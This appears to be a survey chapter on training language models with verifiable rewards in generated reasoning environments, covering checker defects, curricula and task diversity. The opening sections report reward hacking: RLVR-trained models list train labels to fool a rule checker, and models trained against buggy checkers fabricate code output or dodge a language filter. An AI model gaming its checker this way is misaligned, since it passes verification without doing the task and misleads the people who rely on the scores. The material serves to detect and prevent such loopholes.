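In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, some models passed the checker by listing train labels instead of stating a rule. Since the same rule can take many forms, the checker applied each answer to the trains in the prompt and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" produces the same labels, so the checker would accept it too.

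Some of the lists looked more like rules. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several specific cars, and named the cars.

The checker can catch these shortcuts by renaming the objects and applying the same answer again. This check, which the paper calls isomorphic verification, gives every train and car a new name but keeps their colors, lengths and other attributes, and keeps each car with the same train. An answer is a shortcut if it labels every train correctly in the original task but not in the renamed one. When train0 becomes t1, the red-car rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists.

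The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and counted the shortcuts.

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
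| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes), GPT-4 family, GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About 92% of the shortcuts occurred in the two harder tiers, where a real rule is difficult to find but a list is no harder to write than in the easier tiers. As far as outsiders can tell, the models in the last row had no RLVR training, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* concludes that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, also supports this conclusion.

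The same group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* makes the contrast less sharp. Of its 56 entries, 30 show no shortcuts, including those for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5. Some models have several entries at different effort settings, and the number of shortcuts doesn't rise steadily with effort. GPT-OSS 120B took 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high.

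A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check, and scored both runs with both checkers. With the original checker as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the renamed score leveled off while the original score kept climbing, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs, and all the results come from a single benchmark about trains, so it is unclear how often other kinds of task would produce the same behavior.

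Renaming also can't catch a list that identifies each train by its attributes, such as "a train goes east if it has a short red car with three loads, or a long blue car with one". Testing the answer on new trains, labeled with the generator's hidden rule, would catch most such lists. But this test is fair only if the examples in the prompt are enough to determine the rule. With only the two trains above, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" fit equally well, and the test would unfairly reject one of them.

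### Defects in two published libraries

*Reasoning Core* checked its own generators for such mismatches, then checked two other collections, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic (a set of generated logic puzzles). It confirmed material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators, all in the default settings.

The language models GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 read the source code, prompts, stored answers and scorers. Separately, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered sampled problems at the two lowest difficulty levels without writing out any reasoning. When an answer did not earn full reward, a stronger Claude model and then a person examined the case. The developers reproduced each confirmed defect by hand and wrote a test for it. Sampling can't detect a checker that accepts everything, because only answers that earn less than full reward are examined, so that kind of bug has to be found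 by reading the code.

Four of the Reasoning Gym defects are in the scoring:

- `game_of_life_halting` converts the answers "True" and "False" to Python truth values, but Python treats every nonempty string as true. Any nonempty answer earns full credit.
- `boxnet` asks for an efficient plan in which several agents move boxes without conflicts. The scorer carries out the moves one at a time and skips illegal ones, so conflicts and wasted moves cost nothing.
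- `tsumego`, a Go puzzle, sets up a capturing move and then adds a random stone that can spoil the capture. The scorer still demands the original move.
- `intermediate_integration` sometimes stores an unevaluated integral as its answer, and the derivative test accepts it.

Most of the other defects are wrong labels. In SynLogic's `futoshiki`, the player fills a grid with numbers that must obey inequality signs between cells. The generator draws each sign at random, regardless of the numbers in its stored solution. With the default four signs, the solution satisfies all of them in (1/2)^4, or 6.25%, of the puzzles. The default solution of `star_placement_puzzle` has two stars touching diagonally, which the rules forbid. In both cases, checking the stored solution against the puzzle's rules would have exposed the error.

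The table lists the other 16 cases.

| Library | Task | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | `mahjong_puzzle` | Labels some outcomes without checking all the rules that apply |
| Reasoning Gym | `syllogism` | Treats arguments such as "all dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all dogs are cats" as valid |
| Reasoning Gym | `family_relationships` | Reverses some in-law relationships |
| Reasoning Gym | `calendar_arithmetic` | Prints the wrong year when an interval runs past New Year |
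| Reasoning Gym | `time_intervals` | Ignores the time of day in one date format |
| Reasoning Gym | `aiw` | Describes a woman's siblings, then asks about an unrelated man |
| Reasoning Gym | `simple_geometry` | Calls polygons convex when an angle exceeds 180° |
| Reasoning Gym | `rectangle_count` | Counts the rectangles it drew, but not those that overlaps create |
| Reasoning Gym | `power_function` | Writes (−2)² as −2² |
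| SynLogic | `object_properties` | Asks about properties that the prompt never gives |
| SynLogic | `calcudoko` | Rounds division results down, so 3 ÷ 2 counts as 1 |
| SynLogic | `time_sequence` | Treats a one-hour time difference as a busy last hour of the day |
| SynLogic | `operation` | Evaluates chains of powers from left to right |
| SynLogic | `boolean_expressions` | Counts "the Great Wall is visible from space" as true |
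| SynLogic | `minesweeper` | Asks for every certain mine but stores only those that a single number reveals |
| SynLogic | `word_sorting_mistake` | Shows a different word list from the one in the reasoning to be judged |

These counts leave out tasks that store one of several valid answers. Six Reasoning Gym tasks do this and reject the other valid answers. In one of them, `codeio`, the model must give an input to a program, but the checker never runs the program on that input.

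The audit should not be used to rank the three collections, because the developers who ran it had already corrected their own tasks until reviews found no more defects. They examined the other two collections only after those were built, and they knew whose code they were reading. The audit also covers only commit 49b0713 of Reasoning Gym and commit d8c527f of SynLogic. The maintainers may have since fixed the defects, so users should test these cases in the version they install.

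### How much checker error training tolerates

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of error if the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all the rollouts of a question. Apart from format penalties, this turns each rollout's training weight A into −A, so the average weight is

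(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A.

At p = 0.2 the average is 0.6A, which is weaker but still points in the right direction. For p up to 0.2, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards. It scored about 2 points lower at 0.3 and much lower from 0.4. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval at 0.2 that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

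Correcting for random checker errors may also help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the false positive and false negative rates separately and adjust training for both. This improved results with both artificial and real checker errors.

A bug in a checker usually accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time, though, and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that this can be far more harmful than random errors. With an accurate checker, their two models went from about 20% to 90% correct on a Reasoning Gym task of adding and subtracting decimals. They then built specific faults into the checker.

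False negatives, even extreme ones, mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. All the rollouts for a question then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy also stalled below its normal level when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output.

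To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues average the weights that an accurate checker would have given to all rollouts containing a given pattern. A positive average means the pattern tends to accompany right answers, as a harmless opening word might. Common patterns led to a plateau if their average was positive and to collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to die out.

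The checker's false positive rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, halving the accepted range, the checker made fewer errors at first but the trained models did worse. Using an accurate checker on one training step in ten was enough to undo most of a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

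Real test suites can be less harmful than these artificial faults. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python problems twice, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred different tests per problem. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems, even though about 48% of the 2,821 false positives rewarded by the original tests were actually wrong programs. The wrong programs that passed were specific to each weak test, and the model showed no sign of learning a general way to exploit such tests.

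Generated environments are probably closer to the artificial faults, because one checker scores every instance, so a trick that works on one can work on all of them. The harm depends on the bug. The `game_of_life_halting` scorer gives all nonempty answers the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The `syllogism` labels are worse because they are wrong in a consistent way, so a model could earn more reward by learning the fallacy.

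### A test routine for a new checker

Hand-written answers to one small instance are a good place to start. The table below lists some for a Hamiltonian path puzzle with vertices 0 to 3 and edges 0→1, 1→2, 2→3, 1→3 and 3→2. The rewards follow the rules of Zeng and colleagues, which give −1 to an unreadable answer and −0.5 to a list that does not contain each vertex exactly once.

| Answer | Correct reward | Bug that a different reward would reveal |
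|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 3 | 1 | The generator and the checker disagree |
| 0 1 3 2 | 1 | The checker accepts only the stored path |
| 3 2 1 0 | 0.004 | The checker ignores the direction of edges |
| 0 2 1 3 | 0.004 | The checker tests the vertices but not the edges |
| 0 1 2 | −0.5 | The checker accepts a path that leaves out a vertex |
| 0 1 3 2 3 | −0.5 | The checker accepts repeated visits |
| An empty answer | −1 | The checker crashes or gives credit by default |
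| Several guesses, one of them right | −1 | The checker searches the text for a right answer |

The next step is to test the checker exhaustively on small instances. Four vertices have only 24 orderings, so a separately written program can find every valid path and confirm that the checker gives full reward to those and no others.

Automatic tests should then run on a few thousand instances of all sizes. Every generator in *Reasoning Core* has a function that confirms that the stored answer earns full credit, that answers from other instances do not all pass, and that malformed answers do not crash the scorer. The test with answers from other instances would have caught `game_of_life_halting`. If the checker crashes or times out, the answer should earn no credit.

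A checker's tests should also include wrong answers that a program makes by altering right ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) used such answers to test deliberately buggy checkers, which accepted 83% of them in mathematics, 87% in structured tool calls and 56% in code. Strict versions of the checkers accepted none. The buggy mathematics checker accepted many wrong answers because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. If a checker rejects all of 300 wrong answers, it probably accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers of that kind. However, a trained model may write kinds of wrong answers that the program never made.

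It helps to test the checker by having a language model attempt a few hundred instances, then reading a sample of both the accepted and rejected answers. If the task asks for a general rule or a program, it also helps to apply each accepted answer to a renamed or new instance.

It helps to run a second, stricter checker on some of the rollouts throughout training and keep its scores out of the reward. A growing gap between the two checkers' scores is a sign that the model has found a loophole. In the train experiment, the gap opened only around step 250, so a 100-step trial run would not have shown it.

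## Setting the difficulty and raising it during training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, weights each rollout by how its reward differs from those of other rollouts for the same instance. If the model always solves an instance or never solves it, the rewards are all equal and every rollout's weight is zero. The instance then uses computing time without changing the model, even if the checker is perfect.

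Suppose the checker returns only 0 or 1, and the model solves an instance with probability p. The chance that n rollouts include at least one success and at least one failure is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate on the instance | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | Mixed groups with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 25% or 75% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
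| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

With eight rollouts per instance and a 1% success rate, it takes about 13 instances, or 104 rollouts, to get one group that contains both successes and failures. At a 50% success rate, almost every instance gives one.

The formula applies to single instances, so an environment's average accuracy can mislead. If the model always solves half of the instances and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but no group is mixed. Zeng and colleagues measure the share of mixed groups, which they call the effective prompt ratio. They train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that draws more prompts than it needs (384 for a batch of 128) and discards those whose rollouts all earned the same reward. A low ratio slows each training step because the model generates many rollouts that DAPO discards.

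A group that mixes right and wrong answers can still carry little information. In ScaleLogic, the logic generator with four candidate answers, blind guesses are right 25% of the time, so a group of eight will be mixed 90% of the time. The lucky guesses get the same positive weight as real proofs would. This is another reason to prefer tasks with many possible answers, where a mixed group usually means that some rollouts reasoned better than others.

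Difficulty also seems to matter when models learn from stored answers instead of rewards. *Reasoning Core* trained a model with 360 million parameters on 95 Reasoning Gym tasks, one at a time and for only 300 updates. The model ended with a reward of at least 0.90 on 6 tasks and at most 0.05 on 45. Training on tasks with intermediate final rewards helped more on other reasoning tests than training on tasks the model had mastered, though the 95% interval for the difference extends to about zero.

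### What a difficulty level should control

Zeng and colleagues require that anyone who can solve the harder instances in an environment can also solve the easier ones. Sorting meets this requirement because a method for sorting N + 1 numbers can also sort N numbers, if we add a number smaller than the rest and remove the first entry of the sorted list. Integration meets it too, since a method that integrates f + 1 also gives the integral of f. Training can therefore drop the easiest instances without dropping a skill that the harder ones don't cover.

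The requirement doesn't ensure that difficulty rises evenly from level to level. In the Sudoku environment, grids are at most 4 × 4 at level 0 but can be as large as 9 × 9 at level 1. A model could solve nearly all the level 0 puzzles and almost none of the largest ones at level 1.

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" can even be reversed. The Reasoning Gym task `count_bits` asks how many 1s a number has in binary. In the easy setting that Stojanovski and colleagues used for testing, the numbers run from 1 to about 2.1 billion, and in the hard setting, from 1 million to 100 million. If the generator draws them uniformly, about 95% of the easy numbers are larger than every hard one. Measuring a model's accuracy at each level before training would show both problems.

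Size alone is also a poor guide, as random satisfiability problems show. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause names three variables, some of them negated, at least one of which must come out right. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and m clauses the expected number of satisfying assignments is

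2^n · (7/8)^m.

For a random 3-SAT problem with 50 variables and 500 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 10^−14. The chance that it has any solution is at most that, so a model can safely answer "no" without reading the clauses. With 50 variables and 50 clauses, the constraints are so loose that nearly every problem has a solution, and simple methods find one. A problem with 20 variables and 85 clauses is much smaller than the 500-clause problem, but its answer is uncertain and a solver usually has to search.

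The difficulty of a random 3-SAT problem depends heavily on its density, the number of clauses per variable. In large problems, the answer switches from almost always "yes" to almost always "no" at a density of about 4.27, and search programs typically need the most time near that point. The switch is more gradual in small problems, and a language model may not find the same instances hard as a solver does. Still, a generator that adds variables and clauses without controlling the density will produce mostly easy problems, and a model will be able to guess their answers from the density alone.

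Problem size can set the difficulty if the density stays fixed. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained Qwen3-4B on 3-SAT at three clauses per variable. Reaching 90% accuracy took 19 training steps with 5 variables, 52 with 8, 66 with 10 and 105 with 12. The hardest problems are near 4.27 clauses per variable, so adding variables at this much lower density would not reach them.

Prompt length is no better as a measure of difficulty. In the same paper, the model needed 80 training steps to learn problems with only "if-then" rules, which had proofs 96 steps deep and prompts of about 3,000 tokens. It needed 98 training steps to learn problems in a richer logic, which had proofs 8 steps deep and prompts of 744 tokens.

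### RLVE's rule for raising the level

As a model improves, instances that once gave mixed groups become too easy. RLVE, the method of Zeng and colleagues, therefore keeps a separate range of difficulty levels, from ℓ to h, for each environment.

1. Both ends start at 0, so training begins with the easiest instances.
2. For each new instance, the program draws a level uniformly from the range.
3. It counts correct and total rollouts, but only for instances at the top level, h.
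4. Once the total reaches 128, which is 8 instances with 16 rollouts each, it computes the accuracy. If the accuracy is at least 90%, h goes up by 1.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, ℓ goes up so that it covers exactly four.
6. Whether or not h has changed, both counts return to zero.

The run below uses made-up counts to show the rule at work.

| Range | Correct rollouts at the top level | Accuracy | New range |
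|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 121 of 128 | 94.5% | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 109 of 128 | 85.2% | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 117 of 128 | 91.4% | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 2 | 118 of 128 | 92.2% | 0 to 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 116 of 128 | 90.6% | 1 to 4 |

Once the range covers four levels, only a quarter of the instances come from the top one, so each check takes about 32 instances. Checks can be slow when there are many environments. If training draws 384 prompts per step from 256 environments, each environment gets 1.5 prompts per step on average, and a check takes about 21 steps.

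The rule never lowers h, and its checks are noisy. Suppose the model's true accuracy at the top level is 85%. If the 128 rollouts were independent, it would pass each check about 4% of the time. But the rollouts come from only eight instances. If the model always solved some instances and always failed others, it would have to solve all eight to pass, and the chance of that is 0.85^8, or 27%. A model that stays at 85% will therefore move up eventually. This does little harm if the next level is only slightly harder, and the three lower levels still supply instances that the model can solve.

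The rule also can't help when an environment is too hard at level 0, because there is no lower level. If an environment's level rises at every check, its scorer may accept any answer, like the one for `game_of_life_halting` in Reasoning Gym.

### Adaptive and static ranges

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared the moving range with three static ones: levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. They tested each trained model on 4,000 new instances of its training task, spread evenly over levels 0 to 19, and on the 50 held-out environments.

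With levels 0 to 1, the share of mixed groups fell to zero once the model had mastered both levels, and learning stopped. With the two wider ranges, the share stayed above zero but far below the adaptive run's. On new instances of the training task, the adaptive model did as well as or better than the model trained on the static range of levels 0 to 20, even though that range matched the test.

The widest difficulty range was a weak point of comparison. Taken literally, the formula for list length at difficulty level d, 3 × 1.1^d, gives 20 numbers at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens, so it could not have answered at least a sixth of the sorting problems in that range.

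The researchers then trained four models on 256 environments together. After 400 steps, the top difficulty level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. They also trained the same models on levels 0 to 20 in every environment. This range included every level the adaptive runs had reached, but the models trained on it consistently did worse than the adaptive ones.

This is good evidence against using one static range for many environments. If the adaptive run only reached level 3 in an environment, 17 of the 21 static levels were harder than any it reached. The experiment can't show whether raising the level gradually is itself useful, because no run gave each environment its own suitable range from the start.

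Stojanovski and colleagues tested gradual increases in difficulty more directly, on the task of spelling a word backward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in two runs. One followed a curriculum (a planned progression from easy to hard), starting with three-letter words and increasing the length whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The other drew words of all lengths from the start. The model trained with the curriculum learned faster and did better at every word length on 500 held-out examples. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one very simple task.

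### Training cost and proof depth

ScaleLogic makes it possible to measure how much more training deeper problems need. For each target depth D, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on proofs of depths 1 to D, drawn uniformly. The researchers counted the training steps T until the model solved 90% of 1,000 held-out problems from the same mixture. In all five logics they tried, the results closely followed a power law,

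T = a · D^γ,

where a and γ are constants fitted separately for each logic.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Training steps after doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| "If-then" rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times as many |
| Adds "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times as many |
| Adds "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times as many |
| Adds "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times as many |
| Adds rules about everyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times as many |

In the richest logic, for example, the model needed 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14. Adding candidate answers increased the number of steps less than adding depth did. At depth 8 in that logic, the exponent for the number of candidates was 1.41, so doubling the candidates multiplied the steps by about 2.7.

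The ranking of the logics doesn't seem to come from their wording. The researchers rewrote the simplest problems with redundant additions such as "and True" and "or False", and the exponent stayed about the same. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the exponents ranged from 0.99 to 2.53.

Compute grows faster with depth than the number of training steps does, because deeper problems also have longer prompts and answers. When compute is measured in arithmetic operations, the exponents run from 1.44 to 3.12, and doubling the depth in the richest logic takes almost nine times as much compute. A power law fits the data better than an exponential curve in every logic, but the richest logic was tested only up to depth 14. Most of the main results also come from a single run per setting, so it would be risky to extend the curves far beyond the depths tested.

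The choice of training problems changes the exponent too. In the logic with "if-then" and "and", the researchers compared three schedules, with three runs at each depth:

- The curriculum started with depths 1 to 8 and added four more whenever recent training accuracy reached 70%. Its exponent was 1.33.
- Uniform sampling from depths 1 to D throughout gave an exponent of 1.70.
- Training only on problems of depth D gave an exponent of 2.36, and the results varied most between runs.

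Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the training steps needed by about 2.5 with the curriculum, 3.2 with uniform sampling and 5.1 with only the hardest problems. In the richest logic, the curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30. Because the curriculum and uniform sampling end with the same range of depths, comparing them isolates the benefit of starting with easier problems. The RLVE experiments could not isolate this benefit.

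Part of the explanation may be when the model starts writing long traces. With the curriculum, it started after a similar number of training steps for every target depth. With the other two schedules, it started later for deeper targets, and accuracy also rose later. The researchers suggest that shallow problems teach reasoning patterns that the model can then extend, but they did not test this explanation separately.

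Training on only the hardest problems may have been slow mainly because, until the model can find some of the proofs, most of its rewards come from luck. A shortage of mixed groups is probably not the main reason, since guessing among four candidates already gives mixed groups 90% of the time.

### Why accuracy falls to chance at greater depths

Training on deeper proofs helps models with even deeper ones, but only up to a point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* tested models in the richest logic at depths well beyond those in training, and let them write up to 32,768 tokens, four times the training limit, so that fewer answers would be cut off. The models trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to about chance accuracy at roughly three times their training depth.

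One possible explanation is that the model learned the full procedure but makes occasional slips, which add up over a long proof. Suppose it has a constant chance of a fatal slip at each level of depth, and guesses among the four candidates once it has slipped. If it scores 90% at its training depth, it avoids a fatal slip 87% of the time, and the rest of its score comes from guessing. At three times that depth, it would avoid one 0.87³, or about 65%, of the time and score 74%. If it scored 80% at the training depth, it would score 55% at three times the depth, still above the 25% expected from guessing alone.

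Slips at a constant rate are therefore not enough. The number of reasoning steps may grow faster than the depth, because deeper problems offer more wrong turns. But even if it grew with the square of the depth, a model that scored 90% at its training depth would still score 46% at three times that depth. The slips would also have to become more frequent, which is plausible in traces much longer than any the model wrote during training.

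The other possibility is that the model learned only part of the procedure. For instance, it might search a limited number of branches and then choose the candidate that looks best. This would work on the training problems but fail on larger ones, no matter how carefully the model carried out each step.

The accuracy curves for the two models nearly coincide when depth is measured in multiples of the training depth. Either a limit learned in training or errors accumulating from level to level could explain this. The second explanation fits because each model trained until it reached about the same accuracy on its own problems, so the model trained on deeper proofs must make fewer errors per level.

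The same paper's audit of traces doesn't settle the question either, because it covered only rollouts with correct answers from a model trained to depth 8. Those traces contained nearly three false statements on average, so many slips are harmless, at least near the training depth. Failed traces on deep problems would be more informative. False statements that became more common as a trace went on would suggest slips, while a trace of true statements that stopped before checking every branch would suggest a partial procedure. On present evidence, a full procedure with a constant error rate looks unlikely, but either a partial procedure or a rising error rate is possible.

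### How much room current models leave

Training needs instances that the model sometimes fails, and by 2026 strong models solved many generated tasks without training on them. *Reasoning Core* tested two DeepSeek V4 models, Flash (roughly 300 billion parameters) and Pro (roughly 1.6 trillion), on its 50 tasks at several difficulty levels.

With its high reasoning setting, Flash earned an average reward of at least 0.90 on 18 tasks, between 0.75 and 0.90 on 14, and below 0.75 on the other 18. On the tasks where it scored at least 0.90, it averaged only 0.61 in instant mode. Pro averaged 0.62 in instant mode, so the extra reasoning helped far more than the extra parameters. These figures may understate what Flash can do, because the tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and long reasoning can reach that limit.

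*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* similarly tested six models on ScaleLogic's richest logic, with 30 problems at each depth and a limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models lasted longer but got clearly worse beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched the 40% that a trained 4-billion-parameter model scored at depth 28. But 40% of 30 problems is 12 right answers, and guessing would give seven or eight.

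Neither test included the strongest proprietary models of 2026, which would probably score higher at the same settings and leave less room for improvement. The scores Stojanovski and colleagues published in 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. On Reasoning Gym's hard settings, o3-mini led with 63.5%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 59.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained specifically for reasoning, scored 40.3%.

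A task that a model fails is not necessarily useful for training, because the low score can come from wrong labels, an unclear prompt or an answer too long for the token limit, and more of the same instances would not fix any of these. When a model has mastered a task, the developer can often raise the level. *Reasoning Core* makes this easy by computing the generator's settings from the level with a formula instead of a fixed list, but it calibrates its generators to stay practical only up to level 5, because instances at higher levels can take a lot of computation to produce.

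## Choosing how many kinds of task to train on, and which

Most experiments suggest that training on more environments helps improve a model's reasoning in general, even though a single environment can produce new instances forever, at ever higher difficulty levels. The benefit is uneven, and the choice of task can matter as much as the number.

### More environments instead of more instances

Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on each of four nested sets of environments, using the same setup each time. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a number game. The third had 16 environments, including satisfiability and shortest paths, and the largest had 256. All four models did better on the 50 held-out environments when they had trained on more environments.

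Training for 400 steps at 128 instances per step uses 51,200 instances. With the smallest set, all of them are multiplication problems, while the largest set has only about 200 per environment. More multiplication problems could always have been generated, so a shortage of data does not explain why training on multiplication alone did worst.

Part of the gain may come from training on close relatives of the test tasks. The held-out environments include `SkyscraperPuzzle`, `CountdownClose` and `DoubleStackSorting`, while the set of 256 includes `SkyscraperSumPuzzle`, `CountdownEqual` and `SingleStackSorting`. None of these three training tasks is in the set of 16. The largest set is therefore closer to the test tasks than the smaller sets are, as well as more varied.

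Results on outside benchmarks are less regular. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) kept the training set at about 16,000 instances and varied the number of environments. They tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks on which the original model scored 65.9%. Training on 25 environments raised the score to 71.2%, 100 environments to only 69.9%, and 400 to 75.2%. The researchers picked the environments at random, so the set of 100 may have been an unlucky draw.

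*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 environments raised its average on six benchmarks from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it to only 50.4.

Training on very few kinds of task can do harm. *PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of puzzle made from photographs to train a model that takes images as input. In Jigsaw, the model puts shuffled tiles back in place; in PatchFit, it picks the piece that fills a hole; and in Rotation, it determines how far a picture has been turned. A separate copy of the model trained on 82,783 instances of each puzzle, and another copy trained on a mixture of 40,000 instances. The table gives their scores on new puzzles, in percent.

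| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| Mixture | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

Training on one puzzle did not help with the others, and training on Jigsaw cut the Rotation score by 19 points. Training on the mixture improved scores on all three. The mixture included only 10,000 Rotation puzzles, yet the model trained on it did better on Rotation than the model trained on Rotation alone.

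A high score on the training puzzle did not reliably predict improvement on other tasks. The copy trained on PatchFit almost tripled its PatchFit score, but its average on nine outside benchmarks barely changed, from 64.9 before training to 64.8 after. The copy trained on the mixture averaged 67.0, slightly below the Rotation copy at 67.2 and the Jigsaw copy at 67.8. With a smaller model, the mixture beat Jigsaw, 60.4 to 59.2. Jeddi and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw does well partly because its checker gives credit for each correctly placed tile.

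### RLVE's results on outside benchmarks

For their main runs, Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 of their environments and tested on six benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and logic. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model already trained by reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems until its scores stopped rising, which took over 20,000 GPU hours. Training it for another 1,100 GPU hours on the generated environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the original problems instead raised it by only 0.49 points after 3,600 GPU hours.

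This shows that training on generated tasks can help a model that has stopped improving to improve again. It is weaker evidence that generated tasks are better than other data, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the original problems, and a different collection of ordinary problems might also have helped.

The second comparison is fairer. It starts from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, and trains one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K with the same setup. The copy trained on the environments averaged about 2 points higher. It did better on programming and logic, as expected, since DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. But it also did better on two of the mathematics benchmarks, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and about equally well on AIME.

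Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of environments, because the generated tasks also had adaptive difficulty and the fixed datasets did not. Both comparisons used models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### The main suites

Developers can start from a published suite of tasks, and the table compares six. Enigmata, by Chen, He and colleagues (2025), contains puzzles in seven categories.

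| Suite | Environments | Domain | Difficulty control | Who writes the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 | Algebra, graphs, logic, games and more | Separate parameters for each task | People |
| SynLogic | 35 | Logic puzzles | Separate parameters for each task | People |
| Enigmata | 36 | Puzzles | Adjustable for each task | People |
| RLVE-Gym | 400 | Programming contests, mathematics, optimization, algorithms, puzzles | One level per task, with no upper limit | People |
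| Reasoning Core | 50 | Planning, proofs, programs and more | One level per task, calibrated up to 5 | Its developers |
| *TRON* | 520 | Questions about images | One level per task, from 0 to 9 | Its developers |

The counts are not directly comparable because each suite divides tasks differently. RLVE-Gym lists two versions of the Skyscraper puzzle as separate environments, while a single environment in *TRON* can cover several kinds of problem. For example, *TRON*'s angle task starts with finding the third angle of a triangle and ends with four-step deductions involving parallel lines.

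*TRON* shows one way to check whether a large suite is really varied. It samples each of its 520 environments at four difficulty levels and measures how much the images, wording and answers change between instances and between levels. It also looks for pairs of environments that produce nearly the same pictures and questions. On the combined score, 435 environments earned one of the top two of four grades. A separate test confirmed that higher levels are harder, as intended. A 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the suite solved 72.8% of the problems at level 0 and 41.3% at level 9.

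Training on the suite of 520 environments raised the average benchmark scores of three models by 2.6, 2.5 and 3.1 points. Each run used the whole suite, so the results don't show how many environments were necessary.

### Having language models write the environments

Writing hundreds of environments by hand takes a lot of work, so he and his colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. They gave it about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "interval scheduling", and asked for eight environments on each, written in Python.

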